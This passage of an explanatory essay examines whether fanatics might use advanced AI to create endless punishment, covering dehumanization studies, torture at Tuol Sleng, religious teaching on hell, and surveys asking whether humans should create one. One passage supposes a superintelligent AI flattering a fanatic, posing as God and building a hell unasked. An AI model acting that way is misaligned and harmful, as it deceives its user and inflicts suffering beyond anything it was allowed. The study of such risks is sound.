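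To correct for this, the researchers measured hostility more thoroughly in new surveys of 3,773 Americans, Russians, Ukrainians, Israelis, Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India in 2023 and 2024. Most of the questions about violence concerned extreme acts, such as executing captured soldiers or killing everyone on the other side. Dehumanization predicted support for violence in all seven samples, even after accounting for hatred, disgust and the belief that the other group was immoral. In every sample except the Palestinian one, if people rated the other group's humanness at 70 or less out of 100, the researchers also asked whether they meant it. Of these 1,180 people, 59 percent said they literally believed the group was less than human.

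This is compatible with the thumb experiment because the two teams measured different things. Rai and colleagues asked whether the victim could think and feel, while Landry and colleagues asked directly how human the group was. Someone can call his enemies subhuman and still be sure they feel pain. Landry and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from using one word for both attitudes. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) had already defended their narrow definition against critics who wanted a broader one.

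Explicit dehumanization also tends to accompany moral condemnation. In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013) found that people who felt more disgust, anger and contempt at a crime also dehumanized the offender more. Self-righteousness may have a similar effect. *When virtues are weaponized* (2026), which reports five studies with 1,158 participants, links a sense of moral superiority to greater dehumanization of other groups. In the surveys Landry and colleagues ran in 2023 and 2024, people who literally saw the other group as less than human were more likely to describe it as inherently depraved. A punisher who believes that will not expect remorse, and so loses one natural reason to limit the punishment.

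An experiment by Landry and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the two theories. Some of the 753 American participants read an article and watched testimony in which Russian soldiers regretted invading Ukraine or described disobeying orders. They supported war crimes against Russian soldiers less than participants who saw neither, by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers attribute much of the difference to reduced dehumanization. But a remorseful soldier also seems to deserve less punishment, so Fiske and Rai could have predicted the same result. Changes in how immoral the soldiers seemed did not separately explain the drop, which counts against that explanation, but the researchers did not ask participants what the soldiers deserved.

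### Torture at Tuol Sleng

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, held at least 12,000 people at Tuol Sleng, a secret prison in Phnom Penh. Nearly all of them died. Interrogators beat prisoners and gave them electric shocks until they confessed to working for the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam and named accomplices, whom the regime could then arrest.

Both kinds of cruelty occurred there. Medical staff drained some prisoners of blood for transfusions until they died, as one might expect of people who saw their victims as raw material. But interrogators also made prisoners bow to a picture of a dog with the head of Ho Chi Minh, the Vietnamese communist leader. This was a way of shaming them as traitors, which required seeing them as people.

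Most of the torture happened for a more practical reason, because interrogators had to produce confessions. A manual told them that they were hurting prisoners to get answers, not for fun. The confessions were mostly fantasy, but the ideology made them seem necessary. The Khmer Rouge called the party leadership Angkar, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes their slogan "Angkar is an organization that cannot make mistakes". If the party could not make mistakes, its failures had to be sabotage and the people it arrested had to be guilty. An interrogator who was certain of this would keep hurting an innocent man until he confessed, even if the interrogator did not value pain for its own sake.

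Deterrence explains less, because the regime kept the prison secret. Fear and obedience explain much of the staff's behavior. Many guards were teenagers or very young men. The regime imprisoned and killed a number of its own interrogators, so refusing an order was dangerous and zeal was a form of protection. People sometimes obey without such a threat. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers gave what they believed were real electric shocks, up to the maximum level, because an experimenter told them to continue. LMU Magazine's *Deconstructing Cruelty* explains that the psychologist Albert Bandura included shifting responsibility to an authority among the ways people switch off their own moral rules.

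Obedience and ambition explain why people carry out cruel orders, but someone still has to give them. The leaders of the Khmer Rouge wanted traitors exposed and destroyed, and they had prisoners killed once their confessions were complete. The humiliation of victims suggests that moral hatred added cruelty to the killing, but not that the leaders wanted to keep their enemies in pain forever.

Public atrocities fit the theory of virtuous violence better. Lynch mobs in the American South often claimed to be bringing the guilty to justice, as Over notes, and ISIS fighters proudly distributed films of themselves burning captives alive. But even in these cases the victims' pain was also useful to the perpetrators, because such spectacles frighten enemies and attract recruits.

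### Cruelty through machines

An actor who could use machines to cause suffering remotely would need few or no human torturers. If he were merely indifferent to his victims, he would probably use the machines to kill or exploit them more efficiently. The Nazis turned from shooting to gas partly because shooting distressed the men who had to do it and gas killed faster. An indifferent actor could still cause enormous suffering while pursuing something useful, such as cheap labor, but he would accept a painless substitute that worked as well.

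Machines would suit someone who wanted to punish, because they could keep his victims alive and conscious without relying on guards who might tire, take bribes or feel pity. Careerism and fear would explain less of the cruelty, since machines have no careers and need not feel fear. The outcome would depend more on what the person giving the orders wanted.

Any people who remained involved might also become less likely to object. For *Eerily Just Validating*, researchers interviewed American and Ukrainian soldiers about killing. They found that military institutions suppress individuality and automate lethal action, which leads soldiers to experience themselves as instruments. This dulls moral reflection and can even let soldiers take professional pride in killing.

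The theory of virtuous violence also gives some reason to doubt that righteous punishers would want endless, remote torment. According to the subtitle of Fiske and Rai's book, people hurt and kill "to create, sustain, end, and honor social relationships". Such violence has an audience, whether the victim, the family or the community. Tormenting people out of sight, long after they have submitted and everyone else has understood the message, would do little for any relationship. To want this anyway, the punisher would have to care that the guilty suffer even when no other human knows. A religious fanatic might find this easier than most, because he may believe that God is watching.

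## What religions teach about eternal punishment and how many believers accept it

Christianity has about 2.4 billion followers and Islam about 2 billion, and both traditionally teach that God will punish some people after death without end. A fanatic in either religion therefore already has a model for the endless punishment that the motive premise describes. But "believing in hell" can mean at least four things: that hell exists, that people there suffer consciously and forever, that a large part of humanity will go there, and that it is good that they do. Many people accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, a mother may believe that her unbelieving son is going to burn forever and pray every night that he won't. She accepts that hell is real and endless but does not want anyone to go there, whereas the motive premise is about people who want others to be punished this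 way.

### Christian doctrine and its rivals

Augustine's *City of God*, finished around 426, gave Western Christianity its most influential defense of an endless hell. Sceptics doubted that a body could burn forever without burning up, so he collected supposed examples from nature, such as salamanders that lived in fire and peacock flesh that did not rot. He thought more people would be damned than saved, because God wanted to show what all of humanity deserved. Some Christians hoped the punishment would eventually end. Augustine answered that the Church could not promise relief even to the devil, since this would cancel the sentence that Christ, in Matthew 25, said he would pronounce. That sentence sends the wicked to eternal punishment and the righteous to eternal life, and Augustine thought it absurd to read "eternal" as endless for the righteous but not for the wicked.

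Whether the saved would enjoy the sight of hell is a separate matter. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, as writing that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked" and that they see the sufferings of the damned so that their own happiness may be more delightful. This quotation joins pieces of two separate articles in the Supplement to Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* and leaves out his answer to the question. The words about rejoicing come from one of the short arguments that he sets out before giving his own view, which is that the saints do not rejoice in the punishment as such. They rejoice in God's justice and in their own escape, and the punishment causes their joy only indirectly. To enjoy another person's suffering for itself, he adds, belongs to hatred. (Editors put the Supplement together from a commentary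 that Aquinas had written earlier in his career.)

Aquinas also holds that the saints feel no pity for the damned, because pitying people means wishing their misery would end, and wishing that for the damned would go against divine justice. Someone who took these saints as his model would have no reason to torment people for pleasure, but he would also have no reason to stop a torment he believed God had ordered. Aquinas limits this lack of pity to heaven, because sinners can still change while they are alive, and good people rightly pity them.

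Other Christians reject endless torment. Annihilationists believe that the unsaved eventually cease to exist, perhaps after a limited period of suffering, and that this punishment is permanent. They point to the Bible's language of death and destruction, including Jesus's warning to fear the one who can destroy both soul and body in hell.

Universalists believe that God will eventually save everyone. Origen and Gregory of Nyssa held versions of this view in the third and fourth centuries, and the American philosopher and theologian David Bentley Hart defended it in *That All Shall Be Saved* (2019). Hart argues that God created the world freely and knew how it would end, so if any soul were lost forever, God would be responsible and could not be called good. He also argues that nobody who fully understood what is good could freely refuse it forever, because a permanent refusal would have to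 come from ignorance or damage, which God could cure. Finally, he argues that people are partly made up of their attachments to others, so a mother could not be perfectly happy in heaven while her child suffered in hell. In his view, saints who felt no pity for the damned, as Aquinas described them, would no longer be the people they had been.

Hart's critics reply that freedom to refuse God has to include freedom to refuse him permanently, and that the punishment described in Matthew 25 does not sound temporary. Hart disputes the usual translation of the Greek word for "eternal", which can also refer to a long age. Althaus and his co-authors note that annihilationism and universalism are both popular among ordinary believers and supported by scholars in many denominations. Christians can therefore reject the doctrine of endless torment without leaving Christianity.

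### Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism

The Quran describes hell in very physical terms. In verse 4:56, God warns that he will cast those who reject his revelations into the Fire and replace their skin whenever it burns through, so that they continue to taste the punishment. Fire would normally end the pain by destroying the body, but the new skin allows it to continue. Augustine used the example of salamanders to address the same problem.

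Some hadiths, or reports of Muhammad's words and deeds, also say that most people are destined for hell. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites two from the collection that Sunni Muslims regard as the most reliable. One gives the proportion as about 99 in every 100 people, and the other as about 999 in every 1,000. In the second hadith, this frightened Muhammad's companions, and he reassured them that the damned would come overwhelmingly from Gog and Magog, the hordes expected at the end of the world, and that he hoped his own followers would make up half of paradise. This context makes the hadith less gloomy for Muslims but not for outsiders, and a fanatic who divides humanity into two camps could easily find his own division in it.

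Most Sunni theologians have taught that sinful Muslims will eventually leave the Fire and that unbelievers will stay in it forever. Ibn Taymiyya, a Damascus scholar who died in 1328 and whom modern jihadists often quote on war, questioned late in his life whether unbelievers would stay forever. He pointed out that in verse 11:107 of the Quran the damned remain in the Fire as long as the heavens and the earth endure, "except as your Lord wills", whereas the next verse promises the people of paradise a gift without interruption. His student Ibn al-Qayyim developed the case further, arguing that mercy belongs to God's nature, whereas God punishes for a purpose, such as cleansing the sinner, and can stop once he has achieved it. Their contemporary Taqi al-Din al-Subki wrote a rebuttal insisting that Muslims had always agreed that the Fire is eternal, and his position remained the usual one.

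Buddhism and Hinduism also have hells, called Naraka, but people stay in them only until they have worked off the effects of their bad deeds. The stay can be extremely long. In one early Buddhist text, the Buddha says that a man removing one sesame seed every hundred years from a huge load would empty it before a life in one of these hells was over. Someone who tried to imitate such a hell could therefore cause suffering on an astronomical scale without intending it to be eternal.

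Althaus and his co-authors find Naraka less worrying than the Christian and Muslim hells, partly because it ends and partly because its suffering is a natural consequence of people's actions rather than a punishment that a god wants. The second difference is less clear in many Hindu texts, where Yama, the god of the dead, judges people and assigns their torments. But his sentences lead to another life, which may go well, so the people he punishes are not irredeemable, unlike enemies in the Manichean view.

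### Can anyone deserve endless punishment?

The usual philosophical defense of an endless hell starts from the premise that an offense is graver when its victim is greater. Aquinas borrowed from Aristotle the observation that striking an official deserves a heavier punishment than striking someone else. If God is infinitely great, then a serious sin against God is infinitely grave and deserves an infinite punishment. No creature could bear infinitely intense pain, so the punishment has to last forever.

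The main objection to eternal punishment is that it is disproportionate, since a just punishment equals the fault and sins last only for a time. Aquinas states this objection himself at the start of *Whether any sin incurs a debt of eternal punishment*, an article of the *Summa*. He then adds the objection that punishment is a kind of medicine, and nobody should have to take medicine forever. Ibn al-Qayyim's idea of a cleansing Fire relies on similar reasoning.

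Augustine answered the objection that eternal punishment lasts too long for sins committed in a limited time by saying that no legal system limits a punishment to the time the crime took. He took a list of eight legal penalties from Cicero, including exile, slavery and death, and asked which of them could be over as quickly as the offense. His reply defeats a crude version of the objection, since a murder that takes a minute can deserve decades in prison because of the harm and the intention. But the harm that any human being can do is finite. If one man had caused all 266 million deaths in the count of atrocities since 1800, and had to suffer for a century for each of them, his sentence would last 26.6 billion years, but it would still end.

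The defense therefore depends on God's infinite greatness, and it is doubtful that this greatness makes offenses against God infinitely grave. Even if offenses become graver as the victim's status rises, their gravity may have a limit. Suppose that an offense against a victim of status *s* has gravity *s*/(1 + *s*). Gravity then always increases with status but never exceeds 1, however great the victim. It is also unclear why status should count at all when the victim cannot be hurt, or when the offender did not know whom he was offending.

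If every serious sin were infinitely grave, a thief would seem to deserve as much punishment as a mass murderer. Aquinas avoids this conclusion by holding that the pain varies in severity but not in duration. Suppose the thief suffers at intensity 1 and the murderer at intensity 100. After *t* years they have suffered *t* and 100*t*, so the murderer has always suffered 100 times as much. But the thief's total also grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds any finite amount he could have deserved.

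Aquinas had another argument, which does not depend on the victim being infinite. A person who dies without repenting remains guilty, and if he can never repent after death, his guilt and his punishment both last forever. This is more plausible, because the punishment lasts only as long as the guilt. But it is hard to explain why the dead cannot repent. If God prevents them, he is keeping them guilty, and if they merely refuse, it is hard to be sure that none of them would change his mind, even after a billion years.

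Neither argument would justify humans in punishing anyone forever. An offense against a neighbor, a nation or a party is not an offense against an infinite being, and a human jailer could not know that a prisoner would never repent. But someone who regarded his cause as infinitely valuable could reason in a similar way, even if he did not believe in God.

### How many people believe in hell

In most surveys, more than half of Americans say they believe in hell, though the share depends on the wording. Gallup's *Belief in Five Spiritual Entities Edges Down to New Lows* reports that 59 percent did in May 2023, in a poll that let respondents say they were unsure and did not specify that punishment in hell is eternal. *Religious and spiritual beliefs* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023–24, 55 percent believed in a place of eternal punishment for people who lead bad lives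 and die without being sorry. In Lifeway Research's *2025 State of American Theology Study* (2025), which the Christian organization Ligonier Ministries sponsored, 57 percent of the 3,001 adults surveyed in January 2025 agreed that hell is a real place where certain people will be punished forever, including 37 percent who agreed strongly. In Verasight's *Many Americans think heaven or hell follows death* (2026), 1,000 people had to choose a single account of what follows death, and only 44 percent chose an afterlife such as heaven or hell.

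Believers' views do not always match official doctrine. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 82 percent of evangelical Protestants and 77 percent of Muslims believed in an eternal hell, but so did 43 percent of American Buddhists and 42 percent of American Hindus, whose traditions mostly teach a temporary one. The figure was 69 percent among Catholics and 25 percent among people with no religion.

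Fewer people think that unbelievers go to hell just for not believing. According to Christianity Today (2021), a Pew survey of 6,485 American adults found that 62 percent believed in hell, but that most Catholics and mainline Protestants, and a quarter of evangelicals, thought people who do not believe in God could still reach heaven. Yet Lifeway Research found that 58 percent agreed with the stricter-sounding statement that only those who trust in Jesus Christ alone receive eternal salvation. In the same survey, 65 percent agreed that God accepts the worship of all religions, so at least 23 percent agreed with both statements. These people may have some way of reconciling the two views, but it seems more likely that many have never worked out who they think is damned.

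The survey's harshest statement was that even the smallest sin deserves eternal damnation. Only 23 percent agreed, and 60 percent strongly disagreed. Among people with evangelical beliefs, 94 percent believed in an eternal hell, but only 49 percent agreed that the smallest sin deserves it. *Do three year olds deserve to be tortured eternally in hell* (2018), a critical response to an earlier round of the survey, applies the statement to a three-year-old who snaps jealously at another child for playing with his toy train. Some of those who agreed were probably affirming that nobody earns salvation, without thinking of a case like this.

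Belief in hell varies widely between countries. King's College London's *God, heaven and hell, and life after death* (2023) uses World Values Survey data collected between 2017 and 2022, in which 69 percent of Americans, 39 percent of Italians and 26 percent of Britons believed in hell. Earlier rounds of the survey found nearly universal belief in Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan. In Morocco, 90 percent of people said that their religion was the only acceptable one, compared with 12 percent in Britain. That question measures intolerance of other faiths, not a desire for their followers to suffer in hell, but it suggests that more of a fanatic's premises are already widely accepted in Morocco than in Britain.

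Belief in hell can persist as societies become more secular. In the United States, it has fallen by 12 percentage points since 2001, according to Gallup, but much of the decline reflects the growing number of Americans who have no religion. Among Americans who have a religion, Smith and colleagues found that belief in hell had risen slightly since 2007. The share of Americans who think the smallest sin deserves damnation rose from 18 percent in 2014 to 26 percent in 2020 before slipping back. In Britain, belief in God fell from 75 to 49 percent between 1981 and 2022, but belief in hell hardly changed.

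Younger adults in some countries are more likely than their elders to believe in hell. In Britain, King's College London found that 32 percent of Generation Z did, compared with 18 percent of baby boomers. The gap is wider in Germany, where Evangelical Focus' *Almost half of young Germans say they believe* (2026) reports that 47 percent of adults under 30 believe in hell as the Bible describes it, compared with 20 percent of those aged 70 and over. The Chinese-language Gospel Herald (2026) gives figures of 33 percent for Germany overall and 59 percent for Muslims there. Immigration may explain part of the age gap, since immigrants tend to be younger and more religious. In the United States, by contrast, Gallup found that belief was highest among people aged 55 and older.

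None of these questions measures whether people think hell is a good thing. The 57 percent of Americans who believe in an eternal hell include some who are glad of it, some who dread it, and some who repeat what they learned as children and seldom think about it. In the Lifeway Research survey, 83 percent agreed that God loves all people the same way.

### Judgment belongs to God

A believer can think hell is just without thinking that humans should create one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* states that, to its authors' knowledge, no serious theologian has ever proposed this, and that most would probably consider the idea blasphemous. Paul tells Christians to leave vengeance to God. In one of Jesus's parables, a farmer forbids his servants to pull up the weeds in his field before the harvest, because they would tear up wheat too. Muslims have an even more specific rule, from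 a hadith, that only God may punish with fire. Such rules rest partly on the limits of human knowledge, since sentencing someone to hell would require seeing into their heart as only God can.

In practice the principle has restrained believers less than one might hope, and fanatics who want to do something their religion forbids can often find an exception. Aquinas left the final judgment to God but still thought that the Church should hand stubborn heretics over to the secular authorities for execution. ISIS burned a captured Jordanian pilot to death in 2015 despite the hadith about fire, and defended the killing as retaliation for air strikes.

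Still, heretics and captives died within minutes or hours, and their killers generally expected God to punish the victims afterward. A believer who trusts God to punish the wicked forever has less reason to do it himself. The greater danger may come from people who want that punishment but doubt that God will carry it out. Althaus and his co-authors raised a similar situation when they asked people what should happen if hell did not exist.

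## Whether people would create a hell if they could

Althaus and his co-authors asked 3,082 adults in six countries whether humans should create a hell if none existed. Depending on the country, between about a tenth and a quarter of the people whose answers they kept said yes and gave matching answers to two follow-up questions. That is more than one would expect from research on ordinary punishment, which suggests that people want wrongdoers to suffer, but only in proportion to the crime.

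### Why people ordinarily punish

In 2006 the psychologist Kevin Carlsmith asked people to recommend sentences and let them choose which facts about each crime to see first. They mostly chose facts about how serious the offense was over facts that would help to predict or deter future crimes. But according to *Punishment*, a 2019 review, people often say that they punish to deter, and there is some evidence that this is true. For example, people are more willing to pay to punish someone who has cheated a stranger if they think that person would harm them too.

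Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated vengeance from deterrence by letting people pay for a punishment that the wrongdoer would never learn about. Both victims and uninvolved observers often chose it, even though it could not teach him anything. Some people evidently punish without sending any message, which weakens one reason for doubting that anyone would want endless, remote torment, namely that punishers want their message to get through. But the participants were penalizing bad behavior in a laboratory, which is far milder than torture.

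Wanting people to get what they deserve is also different from wanting them to suffer as much as possible. *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment*, a 2026 study of Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, points out that proportionality limits retribution in principle, and that a wish to prevent crime can also justify severe measures. *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children* likewise describes retributive punishment as something that ought to "fit the crime". An ordinary retributivist therefore has a reason to stop once the offender has suffered enough. The motive premise requires people who think no amount of suffering is enough.

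### The questions and the answers

Althaus had an early hint that such people exist from a pilot study, in which 22 percent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that, without a hell, humans should create one to punish sinners. The full survey covered the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted a rating of five or more as agreement:

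- Create hell: "if hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing", humans should create it "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
- Want system: the world should have a system that "makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever".
- Would create system: the participant would personally create such a system if he or she could.

Two further questions tested whether people meant it. One asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, with 11 options from "Not at all" to "Forever". The other asked what percentage of all the people in the world deserve unbearable pain forever, with a slider from 0 to 100. The combined measure counts only participants who agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" and set the slider to at least 1 percent of the world's population, or about 80 million people.

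The table shows the results for 1,084 of the 3,082 participants. The researchers kept only people who passed two attention checks, reported that they had answered honestly and gave a plausible age. An earlier question had asked what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives, and the researchers also dropped anyone whose answers to the two questions added up to more than 110 percent, because those answers contradicted each other.

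| Statement | Agreed: US, UK | Agreed: other four countries | Combined measure: US, UK, Pakistan | Combined measure: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Want system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Most participants in every country set some limit. "Forever" was the choice of 18 to 19 percent of British and American participants for the most evil people, and of 32 to 43 percent in the other countries. Yet more than half of all participants said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said 7 percent or more. So some people think that others deserve endless pain but don't say that anyone should inflict it. A believer who leaves judgment to God might well answer this way.

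Agreement with the hell statement correlated modestly with fanatical attitudes. The correlation was 0.37 with wanting society to uphold the participant's core principles whether or not others agree. It was 0.32 with believing that some sources "provide absolute truths, are always correct, and should never be doubted", and between 0.26 and 0.34 with several items about devotion to one's group or religion. The correlation was 0.25 with sadism and 0.21 with dehumanization.

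These figures support the idea that fanatics are more likely than other people to want a hell, but even a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in answers (0.37² ≈ 0.14). The items that *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes cover certainty and loyalty but not willingness to use violence, so they don't identify fanatics in the full sense. The share of committed fanatics who would want a hell matters more for the motive premise, and the correlations don't measure it.

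### From 51 percent to 10.5 percent

In Pakistan, only 13 percent of respondents passed the checks, the lowest rate in the survey. Of those who passed, 51 percent agreed that humans should create hell, 25 percent both agreed and chose "Forever", and 10.5 percent also met the requirement about proportion. About one in five of those who agreed with the hell statement therefore met the other two conditions, compared with more than half in the United States and Britain.

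The first cut mostly removed people who had contradicted themselves, because the statement they agreed with already contained the word "forever". Althaus and his co-authors suggest that some of them may have valued hell as a deterrent. If hell is useful because people fear it, it might not matter whether anyone stays there forever.

The second cut is harder to interpret because it may miss some people who sincerely want a smaller hell. Someone who wants eternal torment for Hitler and a few thousand others like him would put the proportion below 1 percent, so the combined measure would leave him out. A hell for a tenth of a percent of humanity would still hold about 8 million people.

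The Pakistani figure also rests on very few people. If each country supplied about a sixth of the 3,082 respondents, about 67 Pakistanis passed the checks, and 10.5 percent of them is seven people. The 95 percent margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.105 and *n* = 67, the margin is about 7 percentage points, so the true share could be from about 3 to 18 percent. The six national groups averaged 181 people, and a result of 20 percent in a group of that size has a margin of about 6 points.

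### Careless answers and other flaws

Margins of error account only for chance differences in who takes part. Paid online respondents may also rush their answers, and Althaus and his co-authors suspect that many respondents treated the questions as little more than a chance to express disapproval of evil people.

The survey came up in the comments on *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025), which argued that it would be better if the United States led in AI than if the Chinese Communist Party did. The computer engineer Wei Dai noticed that a quarter of the Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58 percent of humanity deserves eternal pain, which he found too crazy to believe. Althaus replied that this figure came from the unfiltered data. After filtering, a quarter of the Chinese respondents put the proportion at 10 percent or more. Wei Dai answered that if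 the Chinese sample had included so many careless respondents, more of them had probably passed the checks than in the Western samples.

Clare Harris, the co-author who analyzed the survey, replied that people answering at random would very seldom meet the combined measure. A simple calculation supports her claim. A random respondent would agree with the hell statement three times in seven, choose "Forever" one time in eleven, and nearly always set the slider to 1 percent or more. The chance of all three is about 4 percent, well below the 11 to 25 percent the survey found.

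Harris also reported that the result hardly changed when she put back everyone who had failed the checks, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that the checks removed two-thirds of a country's respondents, and that 20 percent of those who passed met the combined measure. If the people removed had been answering at random, putting them back would have cut the figure to about 9 percent. Since Harris's result hardly changed, the people who failed were probably not answering at random. They may have been sincere people who missed a check, which would make the result more reliable than it looks. Or they may have tended to agree with statements and pick extreme options, and some people with the same tendency may have passed the checks. The rule about the two proportions would catch someone who dragged both sliders to 100, but not someone who left both at 50.

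A tendency to agree with any statement is a particular worry because people who have it will endorse all three statements. They will also endorse the quoted items on fanaticism, so the tendency could have inflated those correlations as well. It affects the combined measure less because the questions about duration and proportion are not agree-or-disagree items.

Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. The researchers recruited the British and American participants through one website, Prolific, and the rest through another, Positly, so differences between the websites' users could be mistaken for cultural differences. Among Americans on Prolific, 39 percent called themselves atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent of Americans on Positly. The Positly figure is much closer to the national one. The team worked with professional translators, but "hell" may still suggest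 different things in different places. A Chinese reader might think of the Buddhist hells, which people eventually leave.

Answers were similar but slightly less punitive in a stricter sample of 748 people, who were fluent in the survey's language, gave two proportions that didn't contradict each other and wrote free-text answers that showed thought. Nobody outside the research team appears to have repeated the survey. OscarD suggested having an AI system interview the most punitive respondents and gently argue for less suffering, to see how firmly they hold their views. That would be a better test than more ratings on a scale, because a wish that someone drops after ten minutes of conversation is a poor guide to what they would do with great power.

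The survey makes it hard to believe that almost nobody wants endless punishment. Random clicking cannot explain the result, which appears in countries with very different religions. The exact percentages are unreliable, especially outside Britain and the United States.

### Four routes to a man-made hell

An opinion about hell does not normally call for action, especially from a believer who thinks God is taking care of the matter. Althaus and his co-authors suggest several ways such an opinion might lead to action once the technology to create a hell exists.

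Fanatics may try to create a hell to make scripture come true. People have committed violence for the sake of prophecy before. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently did so partly to fulfill predictions in the Torah. ISIS wasted resources on holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of little strategic value, because a prophecy named it as the site of an apocalyptic battle. But Christian and Muslim teaching leaves hell to God, whereas a prophecy about a battle gives people a role in fulfilling it.

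The closest real case comes from Iran. Althaus cites reports from 2011 and 2023 that senior officials ordered the rape of female prisoners so that the women would go to hell, or at least be kept out of heaven. If the reports are right, these officials committed a terrible crime to influence God's judgment of the prisoners, though they still counted on God to carry out the punishment.

An AI system might also create a hell without anyone asking for it. AI systems already tend to flatter their users, and a superintelligent one might not only tell a fanatic that his scriptures are true but also rearrange the world to match them. It could build a paradise for him and pose as God. If his scriptures say that the saved can see the damned, it might add a hell so that his paradise fits that description.

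The only evidence for anything of this kind is flattery in conversation. The scenario also has a gap, because an AI whose only goal was to please its user could show him a convincing imitation of hell in which nobody suffered. It would need real victims only if it also aimed to make the scriptures true.

New interpretations of old texts could also lead believers to conclude that humans should build a hell. Religions change, powerful people can hold peculiar beliefs, and someone who enjoys cruelty may look for a doctrine that excuses it. Competition within a movement could make that conclusion more likely. In the French Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution, people proved their loyalty by supporting ever harsher measures, and Althaus and his co-authors imagine a movement in which anyone who proposes merely executing enemies looks like a traitor. Such competition is well documented, but in those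 cases it led to more killing and humiliation, and no religious movement is known to have concluded that humans should build a hell. Althaus and his co-authors say only that this possibility is hard to rule out.

Finally, a secular regime might want to punish "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries" forever for political reasons. Althaus and his co-authors consider this less worrying than the religious routes, but their survey gives it some support. Although most people in China are atheists or agnostics, roughly 16 to 19 percent of the Chinese respondents met the combined measure, compared with 10 to 14 percent of the Americans. Althaus cited these figures in reply to Wei Dai, who had argued that belief in deserved eternal punishment is far more prominent in the West. Because the Chinese data are flawed, the figures are better evidence that the attitude can exist without religion than that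 it is more common in China.

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* (2017) with a fantasy of keeping Hitler alive, paralyzed and in agony, until every moment feels like "an infinity spent in the fires of hell". Sapolsky insists that he would never want to act on it, and his target is one of the worst men in history. A secular fanatic might wish this on many more people and be willing to carry it out. Even so, past secular regimes generally killed the enemies they tortured, although they could easily have kept them alive in pain for years.

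### Cheap answers and cheap actions

An obvious objection to the survey is that people can easily tick a box in favor of eternal torment when they don't have to carry it out. Running even an ordinary prison takes guards, money and a willingness to go on hurting people who beg for mercy. On this view, most respondents who ticked the box would never act on their answer.

Althaus and his co-authors reply that powerful AI could make creating a hell as easy as saying one wants it, because the AI would ask its owner what he wanted and then do it. They see this as the next step in a long trend towards harming people from a distance, and they doubt that the airmen who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima could have killed the city's civilians by hand.

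The answer is convincing about effort, but people have other reasons to hold back. The airmen had orders and a war to win, and they knew that the bomb was real. A ruler who knew that his words would take effect would have reason to think harder than someone rushing through a questionnaire for a few dollars. Nobody has measured how much difference this would make, but the Pakistani results offer a hint, since two more questions removed four-fifths of the initial support. An AI that acted on its users' first answers would create hell at the request of many people who had not thought it through. If it first asked "for how long?" and "for how many people?", it would probably find that many of them did not want what they had said.

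For the punishment to last, the owner of the AI would also have to go on wanting it. Suppose he or his successor had a 1 percent chance each year of relenting and ending it. The chance that it lasted a thousand years would then be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. It could last forever only if the wish to punish never weakened or something prevented a later change of mind. But even with a 1 percent chance of ending each year, the punishment would last a century on average, and with enough victims that could involve more suffering than all of human history.

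## Fanatics compared with sadists and psychopaths

The owner of a powerful AI might want other people in pain simply because he enjoys it, even if he isn't a fanatic. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worried mainly about the personality of whoever holds power. Hitler, Stalin and Mao led fanatical movements, but they also seem to have been unusually cruel and vain. Perhaps they would have done the same things whatever ideology they held, and fanaticism is wrongly blamed.

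The two explanations are less opposed than they look. Althaus co-wrote both works, and he and Baumann grant that fanatical ideologies have "plausibly had a much bigger impact on history" than leaders' personalities. They focused on personality partly because tens of millions of people already oppose dangerous ideologies or work for stable government, so each additional person can contribute less to those efforts.

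### Four dark traits

Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of four "dark" traits. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others to gain power or money, and care little about morality. Narcissists overestimate their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are bold, callous and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists take pleasure in hurting others or watching them suffer. The traits tend to occur together, and mild versions are common. For example, many people enjoy seeing a politician they dislike embarrass himself, though few would enjoy seeing him tortured.

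Psychologists measure these traits with questionnaires and interviews. Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, one of the most widely used tools, has 20 items in two groups. One group covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, angry outbursts and lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people would score high on the first group and low on the second, because self-control helps them avoid prison and hide what they are like. Such people have little reason to see a therapist and can easily lie on a questionnaire. Psychologists therefore know less about the malevolent people who might run a country than about those who get caught.

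### What each of them wants

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) mostly treats malevolent people as a single group when comparing them with fanatics. But a sadist, who wants others to suffer, is different from someone who hurts people to get power or praise. The table gives the likely answers for a pure example of each type, which are tendencies rather than findings.

| | Fanatic who wants to punish | Sadist | Self-serving psychopath or narcissist |
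|---|---|---|---|
| What does he want? | The guilty to suffer | The pleasure of others' pain | Power, wealth or admiration |
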